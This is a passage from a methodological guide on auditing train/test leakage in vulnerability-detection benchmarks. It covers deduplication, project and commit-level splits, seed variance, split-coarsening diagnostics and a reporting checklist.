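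A test set from another dataset needs the same checks. Before using an external test set from TitanVul, Li and colleagues removed every function whose repository occurred anywhere in their PrimeVul data. A split by date also requires a search for copies because, as Allamanis notes, a developer may paste old code into a new file, which then carries a recent date.

For a pretrained model, the auditor also divides the test samples at the model's training cutoff. In JavaVulBench, this takes 30 to 90 seconds.

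### Splitting again or deleting

When the overlap is large enough to matter, researchers can either delete samples or split the data again, which keeps all the samples. To make a new split, they link samples that must stay together, such as patch pairs, near-copies and functions from the same commit or project, and assign each linked group to one set.

Projects that share a function have to stay on the same side of the train/test split, so a few widely copied functions can link most of a dataset into one group that is too large to split well. In that case, it is better to delete the copies that connect different projects before splitting by project.

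Allamanis suggests giving repeated samples less weight as an alternative to deleting them. If a sample occurs c times, each copy counts 1/c, so the group counts as much as a single sample:

average = (1/n) × Σ s/c

Here n is the number of distinct samples, s is the score on each sample, and the sum runs over all samples, including repeats. This corrects for repeats within one set but not for duplicates across the training and test sets, because the model has still seen the test function in training.

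Researchers can delete cross-set duplicates from either the test set or the training set, but the resulting scores measure different things. If they delete them from the test set and keep the trained model, the score shows how well that model does on new code. If they delete them from the training set and retrain, the score shows how well a model would have done on the full test set without having seen the copies. But the retrained model also has less training data, and Allamanis warns that this makes it impossible to tell how much of the change in score comes from the copies. For VulRepair, one method gave a score of 13% and the other gave 9%.

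Researchers who have to delete samples from the training set can replace them with unrelated ones to keep the set the same size. Whichever method they choose, they should report the share of vulnerable functions before and after the deletion, because F1 changes with that share.

### Retraining and comparing scores

A single training run can mislead because its result depends on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance decisions in training. After Yadav and Wilson deleted the copies from the test set, VulRepair repaired an average of 13.2% of the samples over six seeds, and UniXcoder repaired 9.1%. With one of those seeds, however, UniXcoder led by 12.0% to 9.7%, so researchers who trained each model only once, with that seed, would have ranked them in the wrong order.

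Soltaniani and Ghafari created five training/test splits in advance and used the same five for every model. To judge whether a difference between two models could be due to chance, they applied a paired t-test, which uses the difference on each split instead of comparing only the averages. This removes the variation caused by some splits being harder than others. But the five training sets overlap heavily, so the test tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

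Samples from the same project are not independent. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) used 32.5 million lines of TypeScript from 120 repositories to estimate how 15 features, such as a line's length, affect the chance that developers later remove the line. All 15 effects looked statistically significant when he treated every line as an independent observation, but only six did when he allowed for the similarity of lines within a repository. A simple equivalent for a vulnerability detector is to resample whole projects instead of single functions when calculating the uncertainty in its score.

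The audit should then report scores on overlapping and clean test samples separately, because a user with new code should expect only the clean score. F1 scores need to be compared more carefully, because F1 depends on the share of vulnerable functions, which may differ between the two groups.

Allamanis also recommends adding a baseline that can only memorise, such as a nearest-neighbour classifier that gives each test function the label of the most similar training function. If it scores nearly as well as the neural model, the test set probably contains many copies. This isn't proof, since the classifier could also score well because of a difference in layout like the one in Big-Vul. It can also score badly despite heavy overlap if the most similar training function is the other half of a patch pair.

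### Making the split coarser and watching the score

Counting overlaps doesn't show which of them the model uses. Gurov's study includes a diagnostic for this, which arose from a mistake. An early model predicted which new lines developers would delete within 90 days, and its AUC of 0.92 seemed implausibly high. He had split the data by file, so lines that one commit had added to different files could be divided between the training and test sets.

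To find out how much this mattered, Gurov kept the model and the lines the same and changed only how he split the lines into training and test sets. He measured concordance, the share of line pairs that the model orders correctly by how soon they disappear. A random ranking gets 0.5. The scores below are for lines that developers removed in bulk or together with the whole file.

| Lines kept together | Concordance |
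|---|---|
| Lines in the same file | 0.83 |
| Lines removed in the same event | 0.77 |
| Lines added by the same commit, or in the same directory | about 0.75 |
| None, but training only on earlier lines | 0.72 |

The steep drop from the file split to the commit split suggests that commits shared between the training and test sets had raised the model's score. Comparing rankings only within a project did not remove the leak, since concordance was still 0.71 on the file split and 0.61 on the forward-in-time test. The leak also varied with the prediction task. For small local edits, the drop from the file split to the forward test was about 0.06 instead of 0.11.

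Gurov concludes that lines share their fate mainly because the same commit added them, and less because the same event removed them. The evidence for this ranking is weak. Keeping lines removed in the same event together eliminates 0.06 of the 0.11, and keeping lines added in the same commit together eliminates 0.08. The two groupings also overlap, because when developers later remove lines that one commit added, they remove two thirds of them in a single commit.

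Gurov tested the forward split at five dates, and concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. The table shows the highest score, which is the right one to compare with the other splits because it covers the same half-year, but it would be too optimistic as a forecast of the model's performance. Gurov therefore recommends testing at several dates and reporting the spread.

The method carries over easily to neural clone and vulnerability detectors, although his model is a set of decision trees built for a different task. Splitting the data by commit, with training sets of equal size and the same share of vulnerable functions, would show how much of UniXcoder's 15-point drop on new Java projects came from shared commits alone.

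### Holding out projects, then dates, then fix patterns

Ievtushenko and colleagues trained one model and tested it on several groups of patch pairs, each unfamiliar in a different way. They formed the groups in a fixed order:

1. They withheld all pairs from certain projects, such as the database PostgreSQL.
2. From the remaining pairs, they withheld those whose CVE appeared in 2024.
3. From what was then left, they withheld whole groups of similar repairs. To find these groups, they clustered the changed lines of each repair separately for each type of weakness.
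4. They used the rest for training and for two familiar test groups, one chosen at random and one with repairs similar to those in training.

The table shows how often a fine-tuned CodeBERT classified both versions of a pair correctly.

| Test group | Pairs | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both familiar groups | 398 | 39.5% |
| New fix patterns | 178 | 22.5% |
| Flaws published in 2024 | 121 | 19.8% |
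| New projects | 148 | 18.9% |

Guessing at random would get 25% of the pairs right. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude from the lower scores that the model systematically misjudges repairs in unfamiliar code. But, as with GPT-4 on PrimeVul, the fairer test is whether the model gets more pairs right than it labels the wrong way round, and the reported accuracy makes it possible to calculate both:

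accuracy = 0.5 + (share of pairs right − share of pairs reversed) / 2

On the flaws from 2024, accuracy was 57.4%, so the model got about 24 pairs right and reversed about 6. It clearly still recognised some repairs. On new projects, accuracy was 51.7%, with about 28 pairs right and 23 reversed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The order of the steps also affects what each group measures. Each pair belongs to only one group, and the project group was formed first, so it would include a PostgreSQL flaw from 2024 with an unusual repair. The project group may therefore be hard because of the project, the date and the fix pattern at once. Only the group with new fix patterns differs from the familiar pairs in just one planned way.

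All the scores come from one model with one training set, so differences in training can't explain the gaps between them, as they could with several separate splits. But the groups contain different functions, which may differ in difficulty. Gurov's method has the opposite strengths, so the two work well together. Ievtushenko and colleagues also shortened long functions to the changed lines and their surroundings, which a real tool could not do because it wouldn't know where the flaw was. Their scores are therefore useful for comparing the groups, but not for predicting how the detector would perform in use.

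### What a paper should report

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The kind of code the detector is for, and whether its users can train it on their own projects |
| Split | Random, project-disjoint or chronological, and which samples had to stay together |
| List of samples | Set, label, project, commit, dates, functionality, patch pair and hash for each one |
| Copies | Number of exact and near copies across sets, by label, with the normalisation, thresholds and minimum length |
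| Other overlap | Share of test samples whose project, commit or functionality also occurs in training, and share with later training code |
| Deletions | Number of samples deleted from each set, and the share of positives before and after |
| Scores | Precision, recall, F1 and MCC on all, overlapping and clean test samples, next to the F1 of always answering yes |
| Training runs | Number of seeds, the mean and range of the scores, and the test used for differences |
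| Pretraining | The model's training cutoff, and the share of test samples that were public before it |
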